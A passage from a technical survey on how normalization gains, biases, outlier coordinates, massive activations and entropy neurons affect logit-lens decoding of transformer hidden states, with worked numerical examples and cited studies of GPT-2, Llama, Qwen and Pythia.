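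ε flattens the lens's output for states with small norms, but the effect is far too small to see at the norms measured in GPT-2. It is the effect one would suspect if norm growth explained the lens's improvement in later layers.

### The gain can change the top token

RMSNorm cancels a scale factor only if all coordinates share it. With gain 1, it maps (3, 1, 1, 1) to about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Doubling just the first coordinate gives (6, 1, 1, 1), which it maps to about (1.92, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32). The last three outputs shrink even though their inputs are unchanged, because the normalized vector has a fixed length and the first coordinate now takes up more of it. The next section covers states in which a few coordinates dominate like this.

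The gain multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. Suppose that in last-layer states the second coordinate is usually small but reliably indicates token B, so training has given it a gain of 4 and left the other gains at 1. At an early layer, the same coordinate might hold something unrelated, such as the token's position in the text. Let token A have the unembedding row (1, 0, 0, 0) and token B the row (0, 1, 0, 0), and decode the early state (3, 1, 1, 1) with RMSNorm:

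| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 0.58 | A, with probability 0.76 |
| Gain (1, 4, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 2.31 | B, with probability 0.64 |

The gain alone changed the top token. The state (30, 10, 10, 10) gives the same table, so the error does not depend on the state's length.

Real gains can be far more uneven than this. Gemma-2 stores each gain as its difference from 1, and Hollowell reports that the stored values in the 27-billion-parameter model's final RMSNorm range from about −1.10 to 81.50. The actual gains therefore range from about −0.1 to 82.5. Even a small value in an early state can have a large effect on the logits if its coordinate has a gain near 82.

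Hollowell's emotion vectors show such an effect. Projecting the layer 31 vectors directly onto the unembedding gave mostly sensible words. When the final RMSNorm was applied first, "guilt" dropped out of the guilty vector's top five tokens and the sad vector's top five became word fragments, but the angry vector's top five still had no fragments. Dividing a vector by a positive number can't reorder its logits, and RMSNorm has no bias, so the gain must cause the whole difference between the two readouts.

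However, these vectors are differences between averages, and the model never produces them as states. Hollowell argues that in a genuine state, the usual variation in each coordinate limits the effect of the large gains, and that the normalized lens is the right tool there. That argument is most convincing for last-layer states, because the gains were fitted to their variation. Early states are also genuine, but their coordinates may vary quite differently. The result proves that a real model's gain can spoil a readout, but not how often this happens for early states.

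Some indirect evidence suggests that the statistics differ enough to matter. Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of a state vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. They found that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of earlier layers, and suggest that the logit lens might "misinterpret" earlier states for this reason. The corrections they trained for one layer also transferred worse to layers with less similar covariance (rank correlation −0.78). But a covariance matrix reflects rotations of the state as well as changes in the size of individual coordinates. Refitting only the gain at each layer, with the unembedding held fixed, would be a more direct test.

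Suppose early states differ from final ones by a linear map, such as one that stretches each coordinate by a different factor. Murphy and Brostow prove that a correction matrix applied after RMSNorm can undo the map exactly for every state only if the map is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform rescaling. For any other invertible map, the matrix can restore the state's direction, and therefore the ranking of the tokens, but the logits will be too large for some states and too small for others. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues avoids this problem because it transforms the state before the final normalization.

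### The bias as a word-frequency prior

After the gain, LayerNorm adds the vector β to every state. In the logits this becomes a fixed score w_t·β for each token, the same for every text and every layer. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* separates this part explicitly, in the logarithm of the odds between two tokens a and b:

log(p_a / p_b) = (w_a − w_b)·(γ ⊙ P h) / σ(h) + (w_a − w_b)·β

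Only the first term depends on the state. If the state barely distinguishes between the two tokens, the second term determines which one ranks higher.

Suppose the choice is between "the", "cat" and "quartz", and an early state gives them scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0. The bias adds 2, 0 and −1. "The" then gets a probability of 0.82, although the state itself scores "cat" slightly higher. If the text does continue with "the", the early layer seems to have predicted it. At a late layer with state scores of 1, 5 and 0, the same bias has little effect, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.88.

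In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm's bias favours common words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues ran 5,000 text sequences through four sizes of the model and averaged the predicted distributions over all positions, with and without the bias (*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, 2023). Removing the bias made rare words more likely and common words less so. The table gives the rank correlation between the bias scores and word frequency. It also shows how removing the bias changes the KL divergence between the averaged predictions and the word frequencies in the training corpus, and the perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human-written text.

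| GPT-2 size | Correlation with frequency | KL divergence, with → without bias | Perplexity, with → without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.78 | 0.14 → 0.83 | 19.4 → 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.34 | 14.6 → 21.3 |
| Large | 0.61 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 12.7 → 13.6 |
| XL | 0.70 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 11.4 → 12.1 |

The bias has a much weaker effect in the larger models, even though its scores still correlate fairly well with word frequency. The correlation measures only the order of the scores, and in GPT-2 XL they evidently make little difference to the final prediction. But Kobayashi and colleagues measured only last-layer states. An early state may separate the tokens less clearly, so the same small scores could have a larger effect on the prediction decoded from it.

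Two further results support reading the bias as a frequency prior, a default guess before context is taken into account. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the bias scores and the new word frequencies rose from 0.38 to 0.62. In the base version of BERT, the states just before the bias is added are nearly at right angles to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. They conclude that the states don't already contain the frequency information, though they report the cosine only for BERT.

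In the 2026 test on GPT-2 small described earlier, removing the bias moved the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. The test used only 60 prompts and its author describes himself as a beginner, but the result is consistent with that of Kobayashi and colleagues, who found a much larger effect in GPT-2 small than in the bigger models.

Even after that drop, the median rank of 910 is in the top 2 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary. A random ordering would put it near 25,000, so the early states do carry some information about the output. The comparison also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the eventual top token comes from logits that include the bias. Removing the bias from the early reading but not from the target would push common targets down the ranking even if the early state were identical to the final one.

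Whether to remove the bias depends on the research question. The logit lens with the bias gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer, while removing the bias better shows what the state contributes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* removes it for its chess network. A study could easily report both.

The LayerNorm bias is not the only possible reason the logit lens favours certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues compared the average distribution from the logit lens with the average final output in GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, whereas the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. They don't attribute the gap to the LayerNorm bias, and the bias alone can't explain it, because the same bias is present at the last layer, where the gap is zero by definition. The early states must therefore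 also differ from the final ones in some way that contributes to the gap.

### RMSNorm models

RMSNorm has no bias, so the final normalization can't add a word-frequency prior in models such as Llama and Qwen. *LENS* (2026), a proposal for replacing LayerNorm, writes each normalization as a multiplier times the state plus an offset. The offset is β − μγ/σ in LayerNorm, where μ is the state's mean, and zero in RMSNorm. With RMSNorm, the order of the tokens therefore depends only on the state's direction.

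Common words can dominate early readings even in models without a LayerNorm bias. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded states from two LayerNorm models and two Llama models on passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at the output. Llama3-8B, which has no LayerNorm bias, showed a similar trend, so that bias can't be the general explanation.

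Gupta and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model relying on word frequency before it has gathered enough context. But they used the tuned lens, which adds a learned offset at each layer. The lens is trained to match the final output, so when a state is uninformative, the best the offset can do is reproduce the average output, which also favours common words. The preference for common words could therefore come partly from the lens. Gupta and colleagues take their additional tests of the tuned lens as confirmation that it reflects information in the early layers.

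The other difference, centring, affects only one direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) prove in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* that LayerNorm's output never varies along the vector (1/γ_1, …, 1/γ_d), provided no gain is zero. Nine LayerNorm models with random initial weights had this direction to four decimal places, and five RMSNorm models lacked it, as the proof predicts. After normalization, early and late states in a LayerNorm model therefore lie on the same surface, with the same missing direction, and can differ only in their position on it.

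### Folding the normalization into the unembedding

The gain and the centring are both linear, so they can move from the state to the unembedding. Each token's row w_t becomes a new vector u_t:

u_t = P(γ ⊙ w_t)

z_t = u_t·h / σ(h) + w_t·β

Murphy and Brostow use this form. It works because multiplying by γ and subtracting the mean each give the same inner product whether they act on the state or on the row. For RMSNorm, u_t is γ ⊙ w_t. The scale σ(h) must stay outside because it differs from state to state, and the bias remains as a separate constant for each token.

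Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, folded the gain into the unembeddings of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models to find which directions of the final state most affect the prediction. In Pythia-1B, the folded matrix has 2,047 columns instead of 2,048, because centring makes one direction irrelevant. In the main analysis, Xu held σ fixed when changing the state, so that the logits would respond linearly. All the measurements use the final state, and Xu leaves open whether the findings apply to earlier layers.

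Folding the gain into the unembedding doesn't correct the logits of an early state, because it leaves the function unchanged and the vectors u_t still come from a gain fitted to last-layer states. In the example with gains of (1, 4, 1, 1), folding changes token B's row from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 0, 0). The new row's inner product with (3, 1, 1, 1) is 4, and dividing by 1.73 gives a logit of 2.31, the same as before. Token A's logit is still 1.73, so B still scores higher.

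The rewriting shows that gain mismatch isn't really a separate problem from a mismatch between early states and the unembedding. A model with all gains equal to 1 and the row (0, 4, 0, 0) for token B would make identical predictions. Both problems depend on whether the folded vectors u_t are the right directions for reading an early state. These vectors are also better than the raw rows for measuring a state's cosine with the output tokens, because they include the gain. But the cosine ignores their lengths. In the example, it is 0.87 for A and 0.29 for B, although B has the higher logit.

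Folding also causes confusion. Hollowell points out that TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, folds the final gain into the unembedding by default. Multiplying a state by the folded matrix applies the gain without dividing by the scale, while multiplying by the original matrix does neither. Two researchers could therefore both report decoding with the unembedding alone and still get different top tokens from the same state.

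A real correction for early layers has to differ from layer to layer. The tuned lens learns a separate transformation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens maps the vectors u_t back through an average of the later layers' effects.

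## Large coordinates, constant offsets and confidence neurons

The final normalization removes the state's overall scale but preserves the relative sizes of its coordinates, so one very large coordinate can greatly reduce how much the others contribute to the logits. For example, if the first coordinate of (3, 1, 1, 1) grows to 30, RMSNorm with gain 1 gives each of the other three a value of about 0.067 instead of 0.58. They then contribute about a ninth as much to the logits, although their values before normalization are the same.

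More generally, let s be the part of a state that distinguishes between tokens and a another part at right angles to it. Leaving out centring, the gain and ε, the length of s after normalization is

√d / √(1 + R²), where R = ‖a‖ / ‖s‖

The length of s after normalization is 32 percent of the total if a is three times as long as s, and 10 percent if a is ten times as long. Multiplying the whole state by a constant doesn't change R, but this scale invariance doesn't prevent a from reducing the share of s. In real models, a can be a few huge coordinates, a vector that all states share, or the output of neurons that regulate confidence.

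### Outlier coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates often dominate comparisons between states. The cosine between u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so they could measure each coordinate's contribution. They averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, in four models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates each.

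In GPT-2 small, the top three coordinates account for 16 percent of the average cosine at the embedding, 64 percent after the first layer and 81 percent after layer 11. The concentration is more extreme in XLNet, where the top coordinate alone contributes 4 percent at layer 2, 70 percent at layer 5 and over 99 percent at layer 11. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180 and the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77, so that one coordinate holds nearly 99 percent of the squared norm. GPT-2's figures are the most relevant to the logit lens because it is the only pre-normalization model of the four.

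Timkey and van Schijndel call the few coordinates that dominate such comparisons "rogue dimensions". Their averages lie far from zero and their variance is unusually high. They don't dominate the model's predictions in the same way, since zeroing them in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the output probabilities. But the researchers zeroed a coordinate by setting its gain and bias in the normalization layer to zero, which leaves the coordinate in the divisor. The test therefore shows that these coordinates add little to the logits directly, but it can't detect any effect they have through the normalization scale.

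The finding also makes cosine similarity a less reliable measure of late alignment. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three coordinates at layer 11 of GPT-2, the resulting cosines explained only 35 percent of the variance in the original ones. They compared different tokens at the same layer, but a few coordinates can dominate a cosine between an early and a late state just as easily, because it is the same kind of sum.

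### Massive activations

Some outliers occur at only a few token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at its layer. In a short prompt, Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values. In one example, the four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median magnitude was 0.2. In this model, they always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, they reach 7,100 and also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

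Sun, Chen and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in Llama 2 7B that are moderately large at many positions, and none of them is a massive-activation coordinate.

At an affected position, normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to nearly zero. Suppose the values 2,622 and 1,547 belong to the same token. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, these two values alone give a root mean square of about 48. Before the gain, RMSNorm therefore turns an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004 and the value 2,622 into 55, close to the maximum possible value of 64.

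Tokens with massive activations also end up with nearly the same normalized state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the ratios between the large values barely vary from token to token. (In the Llama 2 7B example, 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7.) In Llama 2 7B, the affected states differ before the massive activations appear, but afterwards the cosines between them approach 1. The logit lens should therefore give nearly the same prediction at all these positions, whatever the text, or a nearly uniform prediction if the final gain is close to zero for the outlier coordinates. In both cases, the prediction contains little information about the ordinary coordinates.

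For late alignment, the most relevant detail is which layers are involved. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the large values to one or two early feed-forward sublayers. The middle layers add comparatively little to those coordinates, and then one or more late sublayers write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table counts layers from 1.

| Model | Number of layers | Massive activations appear | Later layers cancel them |
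|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

At the affected positions, this cancellation could by itself make the logit lens improve abruptly near the end of the network. The ordinary coordinates might have held a readable prediction since the middle layers, hidden because two values made up nearly all of the normalized vector. Removing those values changes the state's direction but adds no information about the next token, whereas people who say that a state turns toward the output usually mean that it gains such information.

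The effect occurs at only a few positions, and researchers can avoid much of it by excluding the first token. Being first matters far more than which token it is. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, over 98 percent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention sublayers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map moves it toward the direction that triggers the large values. This explanation is also consistent with the norm of GPT2-XL's first token, which rises early and falls after about layer 35.

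*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the massive activations to a single layer, after which their direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one input coordinate of one feed-forward sublayer. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the sublayer's output contains massive activations.

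Not every model follows the pattern in the table. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in OLMo-2 7B. In Gemma 7B the largest values spike at the last layer, and in Falcon-2 11B they grow in several steps across the middle layers. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports an ordinary pre-normalization model whose large values keep rising until just before the output. Researchers who rely on late cancellation would have to check that it occurs in their own model.

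Some models depend on the large values. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977. Replacing them with their average values left it at 5.13, so they act as constants. Setting them to zero in Phi-4 raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23. A researcher who only wants to decode the other coordinates can remove the large values from a copy of the state without changing the model's computation.

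Researchers disagree on whether massive activations serve a purpose or are a by-product of the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and found that the largest activation was 3,818 with ordinary pre-normalization and 520 with an extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output. Perplexity was also slightly better with the extra RMSNorm (9.8 against 10.1). They conclude that the large values are mostly an artefact of pre-normalization. Yet output normalization doesn't guarantee small values. Gemma 3 uses it, and its activations can exceed 65,536, which is more than float16 can hold. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether models use massive activations because they lack a stable place to store constant information. It split the residual stream into two channels to provide such a place, but the massive activations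 remained.

One huge state can also distort measurements that pool several positions. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) stacked the states of all tokens in a text into a matrix and measured how many directions it effectively uses. In the middle layers of six models, the first token's norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the matrix became nearly one-dimensional. Their proof explains this by showing that the strongest direction holds at least M/(M + R_0) of the total squared norm, where M is the squared norm of the first state and R_0 is the sum of the squared norms of all the others. When M is 100 times R_0, this share is at least 99 percent, even if the other states point in all directions.

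They then removed one feed-forward output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, at the layer where the large values arise. The token's norm stayed within twice that of the others, and the representations no longer collapsed to one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the collapse as a phase in which the model compresses its representations, before refining them in the last 15 percent of layers as the norms even out. The proof also supports a narrower reading, in which ordinary tokens' states need not compress at all. Late layers could then seem to regain variety just because the first token's norm shrank.

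### Drift without the outliers

The covariance comparison of Pythia 12B, mentioned earlier, also helps to separate outliers from other changes. For the covariance matrices A and B of two layers, Belrose and colleagues computed

⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which is the ordinary cosine with each matrix treated as one long vector. Doubling every state in a layer multiplies its covariance matrix by four and leaves this cosine unchanged, so uniform norm growth can't affect it. Growth in a single coordinate can. Two matrices that share one enormous variance look almost identical, however much the rest of them differs.

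Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier coordinates that dominate the covariance. When Belrose and colleagues removed these coordinates, similarity between layers fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. Early and late states therefore differ in more than overall length and two large coordinates.

The outliers also affected the tuned lens, whose learned corrections transferred worse from layers with the two outliers to layers without them than in the other direction. Belrose and colleagues warn that the logit lens may look worse than it should at some layers if it relies on outliers present at one depth and absent at another.

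### GPT-Neo and the shared offset

Covariance measures variation around the average state, so it misses any component that all states share. Such a component seems especially important in GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI model family on which the logit lens fails badly. Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, and it failed before layer 21 of the 32 layers in GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same text, the tuned lens produced sensible predictions at earlier layers, so the states did contain usable information.

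The logit lens was also consistently biased toward the same tokens, which produced the gap of 4 to 5 bits between its average prediction and the average final output. For tokens drawn from the model's average output, the lens's average probability was therefore typically 16 to 32 times too low. Even an early layer with little information about each text could have matched the average output by predicting common words at their usual rates.

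A bias this large makes it harder to interpret lens readings from successive layers as a forecast that improves as evidence comes in. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable in advance, but anyone who knew the bias could predict which tokens would gain probability in later layers. Those gains don't necessarily reflect anything the model computed from the text.

The family's smallest model, GPT-Neo 125M, has a large offset in its token embeddings. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean is a vector of length 11. By Pythagoras, the part that distinguishes one token from another has a length of only about 3. The average cosine similarity between two tokens' embeddings is about 0.93, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small.

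To see what this does to decoding, write the embedding of token t as m + s_t, where m is the offset and s_t is specific to the token. GPT-Neo uses the same vectors for its unembedding. If the embedding of token x goes straight to the unembedding, with no layers or normalization in between, token t gets the score

(m + s_t)·(m + s_x) = m·m + m·s_x + s_t·m + s_t·s_x

The first two terms are the same for every t, so they don't affect the softmax. The last term can identify the input token, but the third term, s_t·m, doesn't depend on the input. It raises the logits of tokens whose own part, s_t, points toward the offset m, and because m is almost four times as long as s_x, it easily outweighs the last term. For GPT-Neo 125M, the top token in this test is the one with the longest embedding, whatever the input. The same test on GPT-2 almost always returns the input token.

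Such a bonus would produce the sort of bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, but it is only a plausible explanation, because they measured states in the middle of the 2.7-billion-parameter model and the offset figures come from the embeddings of a much smaller one. An offset in the embeddings persists until some layer cancels it, and later layers can add other offsets. An earlier fix for GPT-Neo passed the intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding it. This helped somewhat, which suggests that the last layer makes a correction that many states need. It may remove an offset or change how directions map to tokens.

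### What subtracting the mean repairs

If all states at a layer share a vector m, a researcher can estimate it by averaging over many tokens and subtract it before decoding. This removes the fixed bonus that m gives certain tokens. In the GPT-Neo embeddings, subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine between tokens from 0.93 to 0.002. LayerNorm's centring instead subtracts the average of each state's own coordinates, so it leaves an offset such as (5, −5, 5, −5) unchanged.

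The token-specific parts have an average absolute cosine of 0.18, about six times what random directions in 768 dimensions would give. A few directions evidently still account for much of the variation.

Subtracting the mean also fails for coordinates that vary strongly. A coordinate that is 30 at every token becomes 0, but one that is 0 at half the tokens and 60 at the other half becomes −30 and 30 and still dominates the norm. Timkey and van Schijndel saw this when they compared cosines between word representations with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary enormously. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation improved it in almost every layer. They conclude that the last layers keep their information about word meaning, and that a few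 coordinates had hidden it.

Zero may not be the right average for the logit lens anyway. The final normalization was fitted to last-layer states, which have an average of their own. Taking averages on both sides of the residual-stream sum gives

average of h_L − average of h_l = sum of the average later updates

The standard lens leaves out the later layers' updates, including the part that is the same for every text. Adding the average difference between late and early states to h_l gives early states the same average as late ones, whereas subtracting the early mean only moves their average to zero. To account for the constant part of the updates, Belrose and colleagues first considered a lens that adds a learned constant at each layer, then added the matrix that completes the tuned lens.

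Removing an offset also makes the lens's predictions more confident. In the GPT-Neo embeddings, the token-specific part has a length of about 3, out of a total of 11.4. After the offset is subtracted, normalization scales that part up to the full length, making its contribution to the logits about 3.8 times as large. A logit gap of 1 (odds of 2.7 to 1) becomes 3.8 (odds of 45 to 1), although the state contains no new information.

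### The final scale as a temperature

Dividing all logits by a temperature before the softmax is a standard way to adjust a model's confidence, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The scale σ(h) in the final normalization also divides all the logits, so it acts as a temperature. If a layer adds a component that favours no token over any other, the differences between the logits' numerators stay the same, but σ(h) grows and the logits move closer together. With only two candidate tokens, a component that triples σ(h) reduces a logit gap of 3 to 1 and lowers the leading token's probability from 95 to 73 percent.

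The ranking stays the same, except where a LayerNorm bias gains influence as the rest shrinks.

Models do adjust their confidence in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward sublayer. A neuron here is one hidden unit, which writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Entropy neurons write unusually long vectors that have almost no direct effect on the differences between logits. Weight decay penalizes long vectors during training, so their persistence suggests they are useful.

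Stolfo and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's effect on the model's loss passes through LayerNorm's divisor. They fixed the neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the test with the divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed, and in some cases only a small fraction of it remained, which indicates that these neurons act largely through the divisor.

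They can do so because the unembedding shrinks some directions of the state almost to zero. A singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions of the state by how strongly a matrix amplifies them. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding's amplification drops close to zero for roughly the last 12 of 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in the Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models they tested.

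One neuron in GPT-2 small shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers repeated random passages of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. On the second copy, the model became much more confident and the neuron became more active. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average on the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been holding confidence down. On ordinary text, lowering confidence this way raises the loss slightly when the model is right and avoids large losses when it is confidently wrong.

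Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that affect confidence by changing the logits directly rather than through the scale. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the prediction toward or away from overall token frequencies.

Entropy neurons complicate comparisons between layers because they act in the last layer. A logit lens reading just before that layer lacks their contribution to the norm, so it can be more confident than the model's actual output even if both rank the tokens in the same order. This might explain part of the late rise in entropy that Curth and colleagues saw on their family stories, but they didn't test for it.

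### Weak directions can still decide between likely tokens

Xu's 2026 results suggest caution about describing the directions that entropy neurons use as a null space, as is sometimes done, because the term means directions with no effect on the output. Xu took the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the final state's component in them with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. Xu held the normalization's scale fixed throughout, so the changes could not affect the output through that scale, as entropy neurons do.

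In all ten models, the changes in the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes did. Yet the weak-direction changes affected the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, and the loss as well. The result also held when Xu recomputed the scale after each change.

The weakest directions have this excess effect because they help separate the most likely tokens from each other. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Raising or lowering the logits of thousands of implausible tokens hardly affects the prediction, but a small change in the gap between "cup" and "glass" can change which one ranks first. Xu found that the weakest 5 percent of directions contain several times more of the difference between the two most likely tokens than chance would predict. Raising the softmax temperature removed the excess effect, as this explanation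 implies, because a flatter prediction gives the implausible tokens more weight.

The two findings are compatible. Stolfo and colleagues' near-null directions make up about 1.6 percent of the total in GPT-2 small, and they used about 1 percent for Llama 2 7B. Xu's band is several times wider and comes from partly different models. The weakest directions might have almost no direct effect, while slightly stronger ones help choose between likely tokens. A component that barely moves the logits on average isn't necessarily a pure confidence control. To show that it is, a test has to hold the scale fixed and measure the effect on the likely tokens as well as the average over the vocabulary.

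The same token-specific content can therefore give a logit-lens probability of 73 percent at an early layer and 95 percent at a late one. The training loss depends only on the final output, so training adjusts the balance between that content and the rest of the state only for the last layer. An early state may also contain offsets, outliers and information that later layers use, all of which add to σ(h) in amounts that training hasn't calibrated for decoding. So early and late probabilities are not on the same scale of confidence, even where the token rankings are comparable. Fitting one temperature per layer would help only partly, because the balance also differs between tokens at the same layer, with the largest difference between the first token and the others.

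## Decoding methods in which the norm changes the result

The standard logit lens cancels a state's length, but several other common decoding methods don't. Some skip the final normalization, and others divide an early state by the last layer's scale. With these methods, norm growth alone can produce a rising probability curve. To judge a claim of late alignment, a reader therefore needs to know what, if anything, the researchers divided the early states by.

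### Three choices of divisor

σ(h_l) is the scale of the state after layer l, and σ(h_L) is the scale of the final state at the same token position. The table omits LayerNorm's bias.

| Decoding | Logits | What the logits measure |
|---|---|---|
| Own-scale | W_U (γ ⊙ P h_l) / σ(h_l) | The model's output if all later layers added nothing |
| Fixed-scale | W_U (γ ⊙ P h_l) / σ(h_L) | The part of the final logits that comes from h_l |
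| Unnormalized | W_U h_l | The inner product of the state with each token's row |

Own-scale decoding is the standard logit lens. Fixed-scale logits are parts of a sum, and the model never makes a prediction from them because it never divides an early state by a later state's scale. Unnormalized logits can help compare vectors at one position, but their softmax doesn't correspond to anything the model computes.

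Suppose a state keeps the same direction while its norm grows 4.9-fold, as GPT2-XL's norm does between layers 5 and 41. To keep the numbers simple, let there be two candidate tokens, let every gain be 1, and let the later state be the last one, with a scale of 3. If the unnormalized logit gap at the later layer is 6, the three methods give these results:

| Decoding | Logit gap, earlier → later | Leading token's probability |
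|---|---|---|
| Own-scale | 2 → 2 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Fixed-scale | 0.41 → 2 | 0.60 → 0.88 |
| Unnormalized | 1.2 → 6 | 0.77 → 0.998 |

A plot of the unnormalized probabilities would look like a prediction forming in the late layers, even though the state's direction never changed. The effect can be much larger in a real model. In GPT2-small, the scale rises from about 2 to nearly 16, so an own-scale gap of 1 at every layer would become an unnormalized gap of about 2 at the start and nearly 16 at the end. The leading token's probability would rise from 0.88 to about 0.9999999.

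A study that reports only ranks avoids this problem if it keeps the gain and the model has no LayerNorm bias. With a bias, fixed-scale decoding can change the ranking. Suppose the early state puts token A ahead of token B by 2 at its own scale, and the bias puts B ahead by 1. Own-scale decoding then leaves A ahead by 1. Fixed-scale decoding shrinks the state's contribution to 0.41 but leaves the bias unchanged, so B leads by 0.59. The top tokens at early layers then look even more like a list of common words.

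### Formulas without the normalization

Some published formulas for the logit lens omit the final normalization. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer to a factual question was correct, with about 75 percent accuracy. Their appendix defines the logit lens as W_U h_l followed by a softmax. It also omits the final normalization from the tuned lens, although Belrose and colleagues include it in their definition. These formulas may be shorthand, and they don't establish that the experiments skipped the normalization.

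Taken literally, the formula would change their entropy measure and parametric knowledge score but not the rank of the output token, which doesn't depend on scale. The parametric knowledge score compares the decoded distributions before and after a feed-forward sublayer to estimate how much the sublayer's stored knowledge contributes. An update that points exactly along the state only makes the state longer. Own-scale decoding would give that update a score of zero, while the literal formula would give it a positive score, wrongly indicating that stored knowledge contributed. Such errors affect a classifier less than a plot of entropy against depth, because the classifier receives each layer's features separately and can learn a different threshold for each.

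Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, deliberately omit the normalization. To find attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text, they score each head by the inner product of its output with the correct token's unembedding row. They argue that the final RMSNorm rescales all heads' outputs by about the same factor when the model produces a given token. Omitting it should then preserve the ranking of heads for that token, but not the relative size of scores across tokens.

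That reasoning works for the scale σ but not for the gain, which can reorder the heads. This could matter for the two Gemma-3 models tested if their gains are as uneven as those in Gemma-2. The final score also averages over many generated tokens, so tokens whose final state has a large norm count for more.

In the three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in the top quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues warn that the score favours heads near the output because fewer later layers alter what they write. Norm growth may add to this, since a head that writes a longer vector at the same angle gets a higher score. Still, the concentration doesn't seem to be purely an artefact. When a version of the score with a tuned-lens correction was tested on Gemma-3-27B, most high scores were also in layers 35 to 60 of 62. In two other models, Gema and colleagues copied individual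 heads' activations from a prompt with the relevant passage into one without it. The most influential heads were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two or three of the top ten were also in the top ten under the original score.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides a token's logit among the pieces that add up to the final state: the embedding and each sublayer's output. Write c_i for the pieces and u_t for the token's unembedding row with the gain and centring folded in. The logit is then

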